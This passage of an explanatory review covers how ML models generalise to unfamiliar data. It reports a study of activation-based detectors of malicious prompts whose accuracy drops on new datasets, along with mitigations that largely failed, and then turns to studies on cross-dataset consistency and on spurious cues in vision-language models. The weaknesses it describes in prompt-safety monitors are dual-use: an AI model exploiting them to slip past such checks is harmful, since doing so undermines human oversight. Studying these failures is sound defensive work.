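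The measure was AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 on familiar datasets to 0.912 on new ones, a gap of 8.4 points. For three other language models, the gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

Seven techniques for closing the gap had little effect. Fomin tested the last one in the table on Gemma-3-27B and the others on Llama-3.1-8B.

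| | Change in accuracy on new datasets |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | +0.4 points |
| Removing the directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with milder weights | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Switching off features that looked like shortcuts | +0.7 |

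These changes are in accuracy, so they are not directly comparable with the 8.4-point gap in AUC. But accuracy on some datasets was up to 25 points lower when the dataset was new, and none of the techniques raised average accuracy by close to that much.

Fomin's explanation is that the information identifying a dataset overlaps with the information identifying malicious prompts. A classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% of the time. Removing the 16 most revealing directions lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The effect varied widely, with a gain of 21 points on one dataset and a loss of 34 on another. Fomin adds that the overlap does not prove what causes the gap.

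The make-up of the datasets suggests a more specific reason why domain-adversarial training should struggle. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. As in the influenza example, matching the features of a malicious dataset and a harmless one forces a classifier to flag the same share of both, so its false positive and false negative rates add up to 100%. Matching features within each label would avoid this problem, but it was not among the seven techniques. Single-label datasets are only part of the explanation, because there was still a gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

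### One shifted test set and the next

Success on one new dataset may also be a weak predictor of success on the next. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tested each model on seven other datasets for the same task at many points during training. Better models tend to do better on every dataset, so the researchers first predicted accuracy on each new dataset from accuracy on the training dataset. They then checked whether a model that beat the prediction on one new dataset also beat it on another.

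The same two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent. After training on one dataset, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on a second but 49.7% on a third, where guessing would score 50%.

The study covers one task, training sets of at most 128 examples, and models with up to 32 billion parameters. It compares checkpoints within a training run, so it does not show whether a training method that performs best on one new dataset will also perform best on another. Its results still support Yu and colleagues' advice to use several test domains.

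### Learning to ignore unfamiliar cues

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) obtained a more encouraging result in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* with models that answer questions about images. They looked for mistakes by GPT-4o that a misleading cue seemed to have caused, such as an umbrella that makes a model answer "rainy" when the sun is shining. They then generated images with and without each cue, and kept the 124 cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

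All fifteen models tested did worse than random guessing on the original questions. This partly reflects how the questions were chosen, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

The more informative experiment tested whether training on some cues helps with others. The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a small open model.

| Training | Questions with unseen cues | Ordinary questions |
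|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original questions with misleading cues | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with misleading cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

After training on the generated images, a second model, Llama-3.2-11B, improved from 41.6% to 80.0% on unseen cues but fell from 73.4% to 56.8% on ordinary questions.

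Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of looking past the dominant cue. On this view, cues are like domains drawn from one population, and a model that has seen enough of them can cope with a new one. But the tempting answer was wrong in every generated training image, so the models may have just learned to avoid it, much as a model could reverse the colour rule instead of learning to use shape. That would also explain why they did worse on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Adding ordinary questions to the training data penalises this strategy, and the small Qwen model still gained almost 30 points on unseen cues, so at least part of the improvement probably reflects the general skill.
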